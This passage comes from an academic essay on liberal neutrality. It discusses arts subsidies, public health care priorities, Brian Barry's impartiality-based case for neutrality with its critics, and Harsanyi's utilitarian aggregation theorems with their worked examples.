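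How far neutrality permits arts funding also depends on what has to be neutral. Following Peter de Marneffe, Lehning distinguishes a legal system that as a whole is justified by neutral values from one in which every law has a neutral justification. The stricter standard rules out a state grant made because opera is excellent, while the looser one might permit it. In his later work, Rawls applied neutrality only to constitutional essentials. In *A Theory of Justice*, he had allowed general taxation to support the arts if this promoted the social conditions for justice. Otherwise, opera fell under the same rule about taxes and benefits as Patten's lacrosse facility.

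### Patten's argument from fairness

Patten can object to arts funding on the same ground as in the lacrosse case, which is that he thinks the state owes everyone a fair opportunity for self-determination. A policy that gives extra help to some conceptions of the good, when justice doesn't require it, leaves followers of the others with less than their fair share of opportunity. So the state has a reason not to adopt the policy, whether or not it insults or coerces anyone.

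Patten gives two reasons for valuing self-determination. Activities don't normally improve people's lives unless they connect with something those people care about, so a state that wants its citizens to live well should usually let them pursue their own aims. Directing one's own life may also be valuable in itself. Patten says self-determination matters more for some commitments, such as those involving religion, sexuality and friendship, than for others. People may feel that abandoning these commitments would be a betrayal, or may have built many other plans around them.

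A perfectionist might answer that a policy stops being unfair to people once they take up the way of life it promotes. If the state subsidises orchestras and a gambler takes up the violin, he now benefits from the subsidy. Sher has argued along these lines and is optimistic about what incentives can achieve, but Patten expects many people not to respond to them.

Suppose 100 people belong to a darts club whose premises cost 1,000 a month, so each pays 10. The state then subsidises music, and 60 members leave for the orchestra. The remaining 40 must now pay 25 each, on top of any tax for the subsidy, and their club may have lost its best players. If the perfectionist is right that darts is less valuable than music, these 40 already had worse lives than the musicians, and the policy has made their lives even worse.

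This is a better argument than the one from equal respect, because it identifies people who lose something and applies to grants as well as bans. But a state that gives everyone equal weight must also count the gain to the 60 new musicians, whose lives have improved on the perfectionist's assumption. The state could also pay each remaining darts player 15 a month towards the premises and exempt them from the tax, which would resolve the financial complaint while leaving the official preference for music in place.

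Patten accepts that a small subsidy seems defensible on balance if it would save opera from vanishing at a tiny cost to each taxpayer. He still thinks it is somewhat unfair, and possibly even in Arneson's windfall case. If cheap opera tickets draw fans away from musicals, the remaining fans may have to pay more for worse shows. Mang, in *Beyond Public Reason Liberalism*, disagrees that unfairness to rival conceptions is a good reason to reject moderate perfectionism.

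Raz defends perfectionist policies in a way that avoids the charge of unfairness. He argues that everyone who wants to be autonomous needs an adequate range of valuable options, so everyone benefits when the state maintains that range. Patten replies that complex liberal societies already contain thousands of options. When people lack access to them, the cause is usually poverty or discrimination, which the state can remove without ranking ways of life. This seems a good answer to Raz. A society without opera would still have plenty of worthwhile things to do, so a subsidy for opera has to be justified by the value of opera itself.

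### What a public hospital should offer

One neutral justification for public health care is that almost everyone needs to be healthy, whatever they want to do. Metz (2025), in *Intuitions about Just Public Healthcare Versus Liberal Political Theory*, argues that this doesn't justify some treatments that hardly anyone doubts public hospitals should offer. Curing blindness or heart disease helps people pursue almost any plan, but reattaching a little toe doesn't, nor does saving a breast from a cancer that wouldn't spread. Fertility treatment serves one particular aim. Someone whose Alzheimer's disease has destroyed all self-awareness can no longer have any aims for pain relief to serve.

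Neutralists might say that hospitals should help patients achieve whatever aims they have. Metz replies that hospitals would then have to graft hair onto people who want to look like werewolves. Metz finds another suggestion in Norman Daniels's work, which is to rely on widespread agreement about what counts as a benefit. He objects that if nearly everyone wanted to advance Christianity, the same reasoning would allow the state to fund churches. Baruch Brody would give people vouchers to spend on care that suits their own conceptions of the good. Metz thinks such a market might leave people without treatments in which they have a legitimate interest.

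Similar problems arise when a hospital can't treat everyone. Metz compares a patient who will remain in agony indefinitely with one who will die painlessly in his sleep. If only the ability to pursue plans matters, the hospital should toss a coin, or perhaps save the sleeper, because the patient in agony can presumably still do something. Metz would treat the agony first. He also considers a robotic arm that is stronger and more agile than the patient's original arm. The hospital should prefer the robotic arm on grounds of autonomy, but Metz thinks it should try to save the original.

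Choosing which lives to save also seems to require judgments about the good. A hospital might count the years each patient would gain, adjusted for quality, or put parents first because their deaths would harm more people. Metz thinks both rules depend on views about what is good or bad in a life. Appealing to health doesn't avoid the difficulty. If health is good in itself, the hospital is relying on a conception of the good. If health is only what is normal for human beings, promoting it is not the same as protecting people's ability to choose how to live.

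These examples are stronger objections to the view that the state should protect only autonomy than to neutrality. Pain relief, like Patten's fire service, is useful under almost every conception of the good, and offering it doesn't rank one way of life above another. A church that the majority wants is different, because it gives people of other faiths nothing they can use.

Fertility treatment is a harder case for neutralists. A hospital that offers it but refuses the hair grafts seems to judge that having a child is a more worthwhile aim than resembling a werewolf. A neutralist could say that infertility, unlike a lack of fur, is a malfunction, but would have to explain why the state should pay to restore normal functioning even when, as with the toe, doing so barely affects what a person can do.

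Sen's capabilities may not provide a neutral solution. Lehning thinks they describe the conditions in which people can choose freely among conceptions of the good, and so support neutrality. Metz classifies Martha Nussbaum's version as liberal but not neutral, because it aims to enable people to live objectively good lives. Any list of capabilities that justified the fertility treatment but excluded the grafts would need some account of why one matters more.

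Metz doesn't say whether we should give up neutrality or our convictions about health care. But the hospital can refuse to give the would-be werewolf fur and still give that person the same consideration as the would-be parent. It offers both fertility treatment, would give fur to neither, and takes equal care to relieve their pain.

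## Brian Barry's argument from impartiality to neutrality

A state can give all its citizens equal consideration and still favour the ways of life it thinks best, as long as it wants the best for everyone. In *Justice as Impartiality* (1995), the British political theorist Brian Barry (1936–2009) tried to rule this out, at least for a society's basic rules, by arguing that nobody can be certain enough about the good to justify imposing a conception of it on people who reject it. Critics responded in a 1996 special issue of the journal *Utilitas* and in *Impartiality, Neutrality and Justice* (1998), edited by Paul Kelly, and Barry replied in both.

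### Two orders of impartiality

Barry distinguishes first-order impartiality, which applies to everyday conduct, from second-order impartiality, which applies to the choice of a society's rules. He uses the distinction to answer the frequent complaint that impartiality would forbid parents to do more for their own children than for anyone else's. In *Second-order Impartiality and Public Sphere*, Sládeček (2016) gives the example of a father who may look after his own daughter and leave other children to their parents, but who has to be impartial in the first-order sense if he judges a competition that she has entered. Second-order impartiality concerns whether everybody could accept a rule that leaves people free to choose their friends, not which friends they should choose.

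Impartial rules can therefore permit a good deal of partial conduct. Barry thinks they must, because people could reasonably reject rules that left them too little discretion in their own lives. According to Cross (2001), in *A Theory of Impartial Justice*, Barry holds that justice requires parents to be broadly impartial among their own children, but not between their children and other people's.

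### The agreement test

Barry's theory has three premises. Human beings are moral equals. Anyone who defends an unequal distribution of rights or resources must be able to justify it to those who get least. And persons are separate, so the fact that others do very well under a policy doesn't justify it to those who do badly, even if the policy benefits 95% of the population at the expense of the other 5%.

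Barry borrows a test from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon to find out what these premises require. We imagine people meeting to agree on the rules of their society. They want to pursue their own aims, but they also want principles that others with the same desire for agreement could accept. Anyone with a reasonable objection to a proposed rule can veto it, so a rule passes only if nobody could reasonably reject it.

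Horton (1996), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Impartial*, notes that Barry uses Scanlon's test to explain only justice, whereas Scanlon was explaining morality as a whole. Scanlon also distinguishes between what everyone could reasonably accept and what no one could reasonably reject, while Barry uses the two phrases interchangeably. The two standards can differ, since a generous person might reasonably accept a burden that she could also reasonably reject.

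In Barry's original position, unlike in Rawls's, people know their talents, their place in society and their conception of the good, so a Catholic takes part as a Catholic and an atheist as an atheist. Barry thinks there could be no real agreement without this knowledge, because if nobody knew what distinguished them from the others, one person could do the reasoning for all of them.

In *Brian Michael Barry*, a memoir for the British Academy, Weale (2010) infers from Barry's examples what the parties would veto. They would reject any arrangement that left them absolutely deprived or too badly off compared with others. Barry's examples of the second kind include establishing one religion in preference to the rest. The parties would also reject a ban on taxing people to pay for public goods.

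The desire for agreement distinguishes Barry's theory from theories of mutual advantage, which say that just rules are those that self-interested people would adopt because everyone gains. Barry thinks such people would break the rules as soon as they could do so unnoticed. David Gauthier, who defends such a theory, replies that people do best if others trust them, and that the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Cross sensibly regards this as an open factual question. Barry also objects that, however many people cheat, a self-interested bargain reflects what each side brings to it, so the strong get better terms than the weak, and future generations, who have nothing to offer the living, get no protection.

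### From agreement to neutrality

Barry's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People want to live under basic rules that everyone can freely accept.
2. No conception of the good is certain enough to justify imposing it on people who reject it.
3. So anyone who holds a different conception can reasonably reject basic rules that rest on this one.
4. So the basic rules may not rest on any conception of the good.

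The conclusion is a form of neutrality of justification, because it concerns the grounds of the rules and not their effects.

Barry's evidence for the second step is disagreement about the good life. As Voorhoeve explains in *Mill and Barry on the Foundations of Liberal Rights*, Barry observed that leading thinkers have argued for many different views without securing a consensus, even among intelligent and open-minded people who considered those views in favourable conditions. He concluded that only modest faith in any of them is warranted. This scepticism limits how confident people may be, but it allows that there is one true account of the good and that somebody has already found it.

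Barry could have argued for liberal rights as Mill did, by saying that people need them to think and choose for themselves. He rejected this argument because some people don't especially value choosing for themselves. Voorhoeve gives the example of the monks who followed John Cassian, a writer of the fourth and fifth centuries. Cassian's ideal monk does nothing without his master's permission, and regards anything he does without it as theft. A state that valued autonomy might discourage such communities or subsidise the arts to promote free inquiry, and Barry thought people who valued obedience could fairly call these policies partial.

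Rules must still benefit people, and Barry's parties assess them by goods that people with very different conceptions of the good can all recognise, such as health, income, education and the familiar liberal freedoms. He argues that everyone could accept equal rights to these freedoms, because unequal rights would usually harm the people who had fewer of them far more than they would benefit the rest. If only Lutherans could hold public worship, for example, Lutherans might gain some prestige and a few converts, but everyone else would lose something central to their lives.

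### Why the argument needs both equality and doubt

If people could show that daily prayer saves souls as conclusively as they can show that clean water prevents cholera, a council that cared equally about all its residents would have a strong reason to provide daily prayer for everyone. A resident who preferred another route to salvation would have no reasonable objection to the official one. This is the policy of Nagel's imagined critic. Equality alone doesn't rule it out, but Barry does so by denying that anyone has the knowledge it requires.

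Doubt about conceptions of the good would not by itself protect anyone. The baron who takes half the water from the common well may be unsure about every conception, including his own, and still make his tenants attend his chapel because he likes a full choir. They can't refute him by showing that nobody knows whether chapel is good for them, because he never claimed to know it. He has to justify the requirement to them only if their objections count.

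The rule that people should get whatever their bargaining power can win them would suit the baron. Matravers (1996), in *What's 'Wrong' in Contractualism?*, credits John Charvet with pointing out that this rule is completely impersonal. It applies to everyone, and would still apply to the baron if he lost his castle. To exclude it, Barry needs a sense of moral equality that requires more than having the same rule for everyone.

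Barry's argument also needs more than equal weight for each person. Suppose an official governs 100 citizens, 50 in each of two faiths. He thinks there is a 70% chance that only the first faith leads to salvation and a 30% chance that only the second does. If he leaves everyone alone, 50 people will be saved whichever faith is true. If he converts everyone to the first faith, there is a 70% chance that all 100 will be saved, so he saves 70 on average. He gives every soul the same weight and is far from certain which faith is true, yet his calculation supports forced conversion.

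Barry can object that the official owes a justification to each of the 50 people he would convert, and that the expected benefit to the population as a whole is not such a justification. But this objection depends on the premises about justification and the separateness of persons, not on doubt or on counting souls equally. Those premises also help to explain why imposing a conception of the good should require so much certainty.

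Carroll (2006), in *On Scepticism, Neutrality and the Social Contract*, tries to justify neutrality without assuming equality. He worries that arguments from a moral value such as equality or autonomy beg the question against anyone who doesn't share it, so he looks for a principle of neutrality that rational people would accept as a bargain. He finds one, under certain conditions, but it is a kind of neutrality of effects, which most liberals don't want. He also concedes that coalitions might reopen the bargain indefinitely. These results suggest that Barry was right to include a moral premise, even though it means Barry's argument can persuade only people who accept that premise.

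### How far the neutrality reaches

Barry applies his theory at three levels: the constitution, ordinary politics and personal life. Neutrality is strictest for the constitution, which may not rest on any conception of the good. It should cover matters that courts can administer, such as religious and sexual freedom. Barry doesn't insist on a written guarantee, as long as people actually have these freedoms.

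Barry also counts some questions of ordinary politics, including the distribution of income and wealth, as questions of justice, although he thinks courts are unsuited to working out the details. But he says that justice is central to only a very small fraction of what a modern government does. For instance, justice requires a society to provide health care, education and social security, but leaves it a good deal of choice about how much to provide and how to organise these services. On such questions citizens may argue from their conceptions of the good, spend money on campaigns and vote for what they believe in.

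This makes Barry's neutrality narrower than Patten's. The council that used general taxes to build a lacrosse facility may have done nothing unjust by Barry's standards if residents debated the plan and approved it in a fair vote. His theory seems to permit an opera subsidy on the same terms.

The consequences can be more serious than a tax bill, as with abortion. Andrew Williams discusses Barry's view of it in *Liberty, neutrality, equity* (Times Higher Education, 1997). Barry thinks no independent standard of justice either requires or forbids laws against abortion. On this view, women can't reject a law that protects the foetus at the expense of their reproductive freedom if it results from a fair democratic procedure.

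Arneson objected that Barry leaves too much to elections. If laws can rest on conceptions of the good, the followers of one conception may win a majority and use the state for sectarian ends. Cross replies that Arneson ignores how much Barry demands of the procedure. Barry requires that everyone have real access to politics and that citizens be willing to accept reasonable objections from anyone. He thought counting votes was not enough and wanted a society in which, as far as possible, the best argument wins.

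Barry (1996), in *Contractual Justice*, also limits what a majority may do. Politicians may balance competing interests unless someone could reasonably reject the resulting restriction. His examples are an anti-litter law that officials abuse to stop people handing out political leaflets, and restrictions on religious debate defended on the grounds that it causes offence.

These replies deal with a majority that ignores the minority or silences it. They are less successful against a majority that listens, argues in good faith and then legislates from its own conception of the good. Such a law also imposes that conception on people who reject it, so the second step of Barry's argument seems to count against it too. Barry can answer that fair procedures give the losers a reason to accept the result. An environmentalist who loses a referendum on a dam, for example, can regret the decision without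 thinking the rules unjust. The losers can also campaign to reverse the decision, but that chance is of little help to a woman who needs an abortion before the next election.

Barry's boundary is also hard to apply. He thinks a legislature may require people to wear seat belts but doesn't have to. Horton says he can't see why. If driving without a belt does serious harm, justice should require the law, and if it is a more or less harmless expression of someone's conception of the good, justice should forbid the law. Abortion raises a similar problem, since many people on both sides regard it as a question of justice, not one of the questions of the good that Barry leaves to voters.

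### Whether the good is as doubtful as Barry thinks

Caney (1996), in *Impartiality and Liberal Neutrality*, divides Barry's argument into two claims, which he calls the Sceptical Thesis and the Agreement Thesis, and rejects both. Against scepticism, he describes someone who cares only about power, money, status and the company of the rich and famous, and who chooses his friends, wife, clothes and holidays accordingly. Caney thinks it implausible that this is a worthwhile outlook on life. He argues that people who disagree may do so because of false beliefs, bad logic, wishful thinking or self-deception, in which case their disagreement gives others no reason to doubt their own judgment.

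Andrew Mason offered Barry a possible solution. As Kelly (1996) summarises it in *Introduction*, Mason's article in Utilitas examines Barry's account of fundamental disagreement about ends. Mason suggests distinguishing particular judgments about the good from whole traditions of thought about it. We can doubt whether Aquinas or Epicurus gave the better account of human life and still be sure that it is bad to marry purely for money.

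Caney gives two answers. First, the careerist's outlook guides nearly everything he does, so it is a whole system of belief and not just an isolated opinion, which shows that some whole systems are also plainly mistaken. Second, if Barry allowed particular judgments about the good into principles of justice, it would be unclear how his view differed from Raz's perfectionism.

This second answer seems to me harder for Barry to meet, since a state can favour some ways of life without a complete theory of the good. It needs only a few judgments that are secure enough, such as that friendship is better than social climbing. Caney doesn't conclude that such judgments belong in a theory of justice. He denies only that scepticism is a good reason to leave them out, and says there may be other reasons.

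### Why doubt should touch the good and spare justice

Philosophers have argued about justice for as long as they have argued about the good. If long disagreement among able people warrants only modest confidence in their views, the same holds for theories of justice, including Barry's. His own manner did not suggest such modesty. In a review, he compared Robert Nozick's libertarian theory to the prejudices of a Midwestern filling-station owner who grumbles about taxes.

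Carroll's work shows how general the problem is. He describes a sceptic who asks for the reason behind each moral claim, then for the reason behind that, until only claims with no further support remain. When two people's fundamental claims conflict, he thinks, there is no basis for choosing between them. If this is right, the claim that people are moral equals is as open to the sceptic's challenge as the claim that a devout life is best.

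Barry admitted that he relied on moral ideas when he discussed what people could reasonably reject, and said he wasn't "in the least embarrassed" by it. Horton quotes this admission and asks why Barry's moral ideas should be independent of any conception of the good when other people's are not. Cross answers that a conception of the good recommends some outcome, such as carrying out God's will or maximising happiness, whereas equality is a premise about how people must justify rules to one another. This explains why equality might not be a conception of the good, but it doesn't show that we can be more certain of equality than of such a conception.

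Patten gives a better reason for treating questions about the good differently from questions about justice, which is that a state can do without an official view of opera but not without a law of property. This is a reason for restraint even if some judgments about the good are certain, so it replaces Barry's scepticism rather than supporting it.

Voorhoeve also objects that people can reasonably reject scepticism itself. The Second Vatican Council taught that human reason can know God with certainty, and that through revelation everyone can know some religious truths with "solid certitude". A Catholic who accepts this can't accept Barry's second step without giving up part of the faith. Barry's reliance on scepticism is therefore open to an objection like the one he made to Mill's argument, which relied on a value that some citizens don't share.

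Cross's account of the parties' scepticism might help. He says that their desire for agreement leads them to adopt a sceptical attitude when they negotiate, so that they stop treating their own conception of the good as overriding. A Catholic could do this and remain certain in private. But then the argument rests on the desire for agreement, and doubt about the good is unnecessary. Horton questions whether that desire is strong enough. Barry allows that people have many moral motives, and a Catholic who believes that souls are at stake may think it more important to save them than to agree with the neighbours. Rawls, in his later work, tries to avoid taking any position on how certain people may be about the good.

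### What "reasonable" adds

Arneson complained that Barry's test amounts to the claim that people ought to follow the moral rules best supported by moral reasons. Nobody would deny this, but it doesn't identify those rules. Williams describes the problem as a dilemma. If people may reject a principle because it is unjust, the test only repeats what they already believe about justice. If they may object only to its effects on their own interests, principles that permit wrongs against no one in particular could pass the test.

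Barry replied that the parties are imaginary, and that his theory gives them a common standard of reasonableness. Cross admits that this isn't much help by itself, but thinks the three premises give the standard its content. Once the parties stop appealing to their conceptions of the good, they can decide what is reasonable by asking what moral equals owe one another. This narrows the question, but people who agree about equality still disagree about taxes, inheritance and much else.

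Other critics objected that standards of reasonableness vary between cultures and so can't support a universal theory. Dowding replies that Barry's account of justice is universal in one sense and compatible with a weak form of relativism in another.

Weale questioned whether the imagined agreement was worth having. He called it an unnecessary epicycle, after the extra circles that astronomers once added to the orbits of the planets, because it produces nothing surprising that wasn't already in the premises. In his reply in Utilitas, Barry made only modest claims for the agreement. Caney had distinguished two views of how justice is related to reasonable rejection. On the justificatory view, a rule is just because nobody could reasonably reject it. Barry accepted the other, the equivalence view, which holds that the just rules are the same as the rules nobody could reasonably reject but leaves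 open what makes them just.

This protects him from Judith Jarvis Thomson's objection to Scanlon. It seems odd to say that torture is wrong because people couldn't reasonably reject a rule against it, when the victim's suffering is a much more obvious reason. But on the equivalence view, agreement can't be what makes neutrality just. The case for neutrality has to come from equality, separateness and doubt, and the test is a way of working out what they imply.

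Caney's attack on the Agreement Thesis goes further. He argues that even if just rules must be acceptable to everyone, they need not be neutral. People might accept a law because of the procedure that produced it, even if the law relies on an ideal that some of them reject. A perfectionist could therefore use procedures that everyone endorses and still let citizens appeal to the good when they decide questions of justice. Barry already allows such appeals in much of ordinary politics, so he and Caney disagree mainly about the constitution and the questions of justice that Barry wants settled without appeal to the good.

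Horton gives an example in which people might agree to a rule that isn't neutral. Some non-Christians prefer a law that protects Sunday to one that protects no religious day, because they think a law of the second kind favours secularism. They might then find a rule that gives Christianity a special place more acceptable than one that treats all religions alike. Barry could say that they would still be entitled to reject it. But the test would then be whether they had a justified complaint, and Barry would have to explain why a Jewish or Muslim citizen who is content with a Christian Sunday would have one.

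### Equality and care

Matravers thinks Barry's whole theory depends on a substantial commitment to the equality of human beings. Without it, Barry couldn't explain why people should prefer his rules to the terms a strong bargainer could extract. In Kelly's volume, Matravers suggested that Barry might happily accept this and say that his book is about what follows for people who already believe in equality. Barry agreed that this was his position.

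The concession makes the argument conditional, but it can still be important because many perfectionists believe in equality, and the question is whether they can consistently hold both views. Barry also called it absurd to demand that a theory of justice force people to behave justly whatever they believe. He can't expect to persuade a baron who thinks his tenants matter less than he does.

Matravers uses an invented Aztec whose religion commands human sacrifice to show how much Barry's moral premises exclude. Barry's theory would stop the Aztec from acting on this belief, as nearly everyone would want, but the theory isn't neutral about the belief. It assumes that harming people is wrong, and so that any conception of the good which permits harm is false in that respect. Matravers thinks this assumption needs a defence that doesn't come from the contract. He recommends that liberals stop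 calling their premises neutral and ask how "thin" they are, meaning how little they assume. Barry's premises may be thin enough for a Catholic and a follower of Mill to share, though the Aztec can't.

Diemut Bubeck criticised Barry from the standpoint of the ethics of care, which treats looking after particular people as central to morality. She asked why impartial rules should always override care when the two conflict. Barry lets people favour their friends and children, but only as far as justice permits. Bubeck thought care and justice should have equal rank. Barry warned that if everyone lived by care alone, families would pursue their own interests ruthlessly, perhaps with worse results than plain selfishness. Bubeck replied that care can extend to anyone, not just relatives.

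The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg invented a case in which impartial justice seems to conflict with a man's duty to his wife. Heinz's wife is dying, and a pharmacist charges ten times the real value of the drug that could save her. Heinz can raise only half the price, so he breaks in and steals the drug. Barry says that second-order justice judges institutions and doesn't settle what Heinz should do, but that a society is unjust if it leaves a sick woman untreated because she can't pay. Sládeček finds this too detached. He thinks a court could convict Heinz and still recognise his duty to his wife by giving him a lighter sentence than someone who stole the drug to resell it. Impartial rules can allow this leniency, since they would extend it to anyone in Heinz's position. Bubeck would still object that justice determines how much leniency is allowed.

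Bubeck also questioned Barry's view that conceptions of the good are a source of conflict. She argued that people who try to live by a religion or an ethical ideal are usually less willing to lie or use violence in pursuing it, and that Barry's parties would hardly negotiate reasonably unless they had already learned to restrain themselves in a similar way. She blamed much of the historical conflict on mixing ideals with political power, but conceded that governments as they now exist need to be impartial. She proposed replacing fixed neutral rules with a discussion in which people modify their conceptions of the good until they find common ground.

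Cross doubts that people with deeply opposed ideals could hold this discussion without impartial rules to govern it. That worry seems fair, since someone must decide who speaks and what happens if a Catholic and an atheist leave with their views unchanged. Barry wrote that if the theorists of care were right, he was wrong, "and that is all there is to it", and he did not claim to have refuted them.

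## Adding up everyone's good with equal weights

Utilitarians think that large gains for 95% of the population can justify a policy to the 5% who lose by it, which Barry denied. They add up everyone's good with equal weights and prefer whatever makes the total largest. This procedure is impartial among persons, but to calculate the total, utilitarians need a unit of value, meaning what they count as each person's good, such as pleasure or satisfied preferences.

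Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, say that earlier utilitarians such as Mill, Sidgwick and Hare mostly took adding up everyone's good for granted. They credit the economist John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it. In one argument, Harsanyi imagines a person with an equal chance of being anyone. In another, he derives the total from assumptions about rational preferences.

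### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi describes a millionaire who prefers capitalism because it has made him rich, whereas under socialism he would probably be a badly paid official. This may be a sensible preference, but it isn't a moral judgment. Harsanyi thinks it would become one if the millionaire chose between the two systems as though he had the same chance of occupying any social position in either.

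On the standard theory of choice under risk, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the utility of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. In a society of n people, the chooser has a 1/n chance of each position, so he ranks societies by

(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

where U₁ is the utility of the first position, and so on. This is average utility, and as long as the population doesn't change it ranks societies in the same order as total utility. Harsanyi, who first published the model in 1953, saw it as a modern version of Adam Smith's impartial and sympathetic spectator.

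Rawls's original position resembles this model, though he devised it independently. His parties reach different principles mainly because they judge each arrangement by its worst position, without using probabilities. Harsanyi thought this rule highly irrational.

Appealing to the equal-chance chooser does not answer Sen's worry about disability. In the earlier example, he would give the disabled person 20 and the other person 80, because average utility is then 5.6, compared with 5.3 when incomes are equal. He accepts a one-in-two risk of being disabled and poor for an equal chance of the better position.

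### The theorem and its weights

Harsanyi's other argument does without the imaginary chooser. It makes three assumptions:

1. Each person's own preferences satisfy the usual conditions of rational choice under risk.
2. The preferences of someone who judges morally, on behalf of everyone, satisfy the same conditions.
3. If at least one person prefers A to B, and nobody prefers B to A, then A is morally preferable to B. (Economists call this the Pareto principle.)

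From these assumptions Harsanyi proves that the moral ranking must take the form

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

Here W is the moral value of a situation, Uᵢ is person i's utility in it, and aᵢ is the positive weight on that utility.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why such modest assumptions lead to a sum with a case in which Ann receives an apple and Bob a strawberry. Let each person's utility run from 0 for their worst fruit to 1 for their best. Suppose Ann's apple has a utility of 0.6, meaning that it is as good for her as a 60% chance of her best fruit and a 40% chance of her worst. Bob's strawberry has a utility of 0.5. The moral scale also runs from 0, where both get their worst fruit, to 1, where both get their best. Suppose the outcome where Ann gets her best fruit and Bob gets his worst is at 0.7 on this scale, and the outcome where Bob gets his best and Ann gets her worst is at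 0.3.

If Bob gets his worst fruit whatever happens, only Ann's interests are at stake. Giving her the apple is then as good as a 60% chance of something worth 0.7, so it is worth 0.42. By the same reasoning, giving Bob the strawberry while Ann gets her worst fruit is worth 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15.

A coin toss could distribute the fruit in two ways. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both their worst fruit. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob his worst fruit, and tails gives Ann her worst fruit and Bob the strawberry. Each person has the same chances in both tosses. Under Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version of the Pareto principle, two prospects are equally good if they are equally good for everyone, so the two tosses are equally good. The second toss is worth half of 0.42 plus half of 0.15. The first is worth half the value of giving Ann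 the apple and Bob the strawberry, because tails contributes nothing. That value must be 0.42 + 0.15, or 0.57, which is the sum of the two people's utilities, each multiplied by a weight.

The weights in this example are 0.7 for Ann and 0.3 for Bob, and nothing in Harsanyi's three assumptions rules them out. A baron who weighted his own utility at 1,000 and each tenant's at 1 would satisfy all three. To exclude him, Harsanyi adds a fourth assumption, symmetry, which says that W must not change if two people exchange utilities. Suppose one person has a utility of 5 and another has 2. Symmetry requires that

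5a₁ + 2a₂ = 2a₁ + 5a₂

which is true only if a₁ = a₂. The same holds for every pair of people, so all the weights are equal, and W can simply be the sum of everyone's utilities. All of the theorem's impartiality among persons comes from symmetry, which fixes how much each person's utility counts but is silent on what utility measures.

The philosopher John Broome, in a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, points out that the other assumptions can't all be true if people disagree about probabilities. Harsanyi's proof assumes that every event has an objective probability that everyone knows, as a coin toss does. But well-informed people can disagree about how likely Scotland is to leave the United Kingdom. Two of them may both want to bet on it, each confident of winning, and it is hard to believe that betting is morally better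 than not betting just because both want to. Broome gives up the Pareto principle for uncertain prospects but keeps it for outcomes. He thinks the case for adding can survive if Harsanyi's argument is about what is good for people instead of what they prefer.

### Pleasure, preferences and ideal goods

Utilitarians with very different views of the good can use the argument once it is stated in terms of what is good for people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who follow Broome here, say that the theorem assumes nothing about the nature of well-being. In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) likewise describe classical utilitarianism as neutral about which conception of well-being its utilities measure.

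Harsanyi himself was not neutral. He distinguished three kinds of utilitarianism by what they count as valuable. Hedonistic utilitarians such as Bentham count pleasure and pain. G. E. Moore's ideal utilitarianism counts mental states worth having in themselves, such as those involved in friendship, science and the appreciation of art. Harsanyi defended preference utilitarianism, which counts how far people get what they prefer.

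He thought hedonism relied on an outdated psychology. People often care more about achieving something in the world than about the feelings it gives them. Someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants the friend to be pleased, and someone who wants to solve a problem may want the solution itself rather than the satisfaction of finding it. He argued against Moore that people plainly have purposes in life besides enjoying valuable states of mind, and that it is hard to see how anyone could prove that they shouldn't. He also found Moore's criteria for picking out such states extremely unclear.

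In their place Harsanyi put a principle he called preference autonomy, on which a person's own wants are the final test of what is good or bad for that person. (He didn't mean every want, since he would correct preferences for mistakes and leave out malicious ones.)

Symmetry doesn't support these further arguments, and they are weaker than the theorem. A hedonist can agree that people want many things besides pleasure, and still hold that getting those things makes their lives better only if they enjoy them. Moore's followers can say that people sometimes aim at the wrong things. If they have to prove that one kind of aim is better than another, Harsanyi ought to prove that getting what one wants is good whatever one wants. That is a controversial view of what makes a life go well, though he treats it as a principle any sensible person would accept.

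### Three people, three units

Suppose a council can afford one of three policies. It can make everyone's home more comfortable, hold a festival, or give people time and money for their own projects. It considers the effects on three residents, P, Q and R, listed in that order in each sum.

| Unit of value | Comfort | Festival | Own projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 8 + 7 + 6 = 21 | 5 + 6 + 4 = 15 | 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 |
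| Satisfied preferences | 2 + 5 + 4 = 11 | 9 + 8 + 3 = 20 | 4 + 3 + 9 = 16 |
| Achievement | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 | 7 + 6 + 8 = 21 |

The council gives each resident a weight of 1, whatever it counts as good. It improves the homes if it counts pleasure, holds the festival if it counts satisfied preferences, and pays for the projects if it counts achievement.

Changing the residents' weights would matter much less. Comfort gives each of the three more pleasure than either alternative, so it wins on pleasure with any positive weights, however unequal. The projects likewise give each resident the most achievement, so they win with any positive weights if the council counts achievement. The weights can change the result only if the council counts preferences, because R prefers the projects while P and Q prefer the festival. The projects would then win if R's weight were more than 1⅔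 and the others' weights stayed at 1.

P has reason to be annoyed with a council that counts pleasure. Comfort is the policy P wants least, and the council chooses it partly because P would enjoy it so much. But P can't say that the council gave anyone else more weight, so P's complaint has to be that pleasure is the wrong thing to count.

The council might try to be fair to all three views by counting everything. If it adds the three rows together, comfort scores 36, the festival 47 and the projects 49, so it chooses the projects. If it counts preferences twice, the scores are 47, 67 and 65, so it chooses the festival. Someone still has to decide how much pleasure is worth a given amount of achievement, and people with different conceptions of the good will disagree about that too.

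### Finding a common scale

When we add the numbers, we also assume that a 9 for R means as much as a 9 for P. It is not obvious what would make this true of preferences. A person's choices between risky options show how large one gap in that person's utility is compared with another. They don't fix the size of the unit, just as the facts about heat don't determine whether to use Celsius or Fahrenheit. We could double all of R's numbers in the middle row, and they would describe R's choices just as well. But comfort would then score 15, the festival 23 and the projects 25, so the council would switch to the projects.

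So equal weights mean little until the scales are comparable. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that someone who wants Ann to count more than Bob can easily hide the extra weight in the units, by multiplying Ann's utilities by it and then adding the results "equally". To prevent this, they use a stronger principle of impartiality, on which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle ensures that everyone is on the same scale, but applying it requires knowing when two people are equally well off.

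Harsanyi thought that people compare one another's satisfaction all the time. For example, a family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to decide who needs it most. He said they do this by imaginative empathy, with each member imagining being in another's position, with that person's tastes, education and character, and asking how much satisfaction the nut would then bring. Someone who hates fish must likewise use a fish lover's tastes, not his own, to judge how much the fish lover would enjoy a fish dinner.

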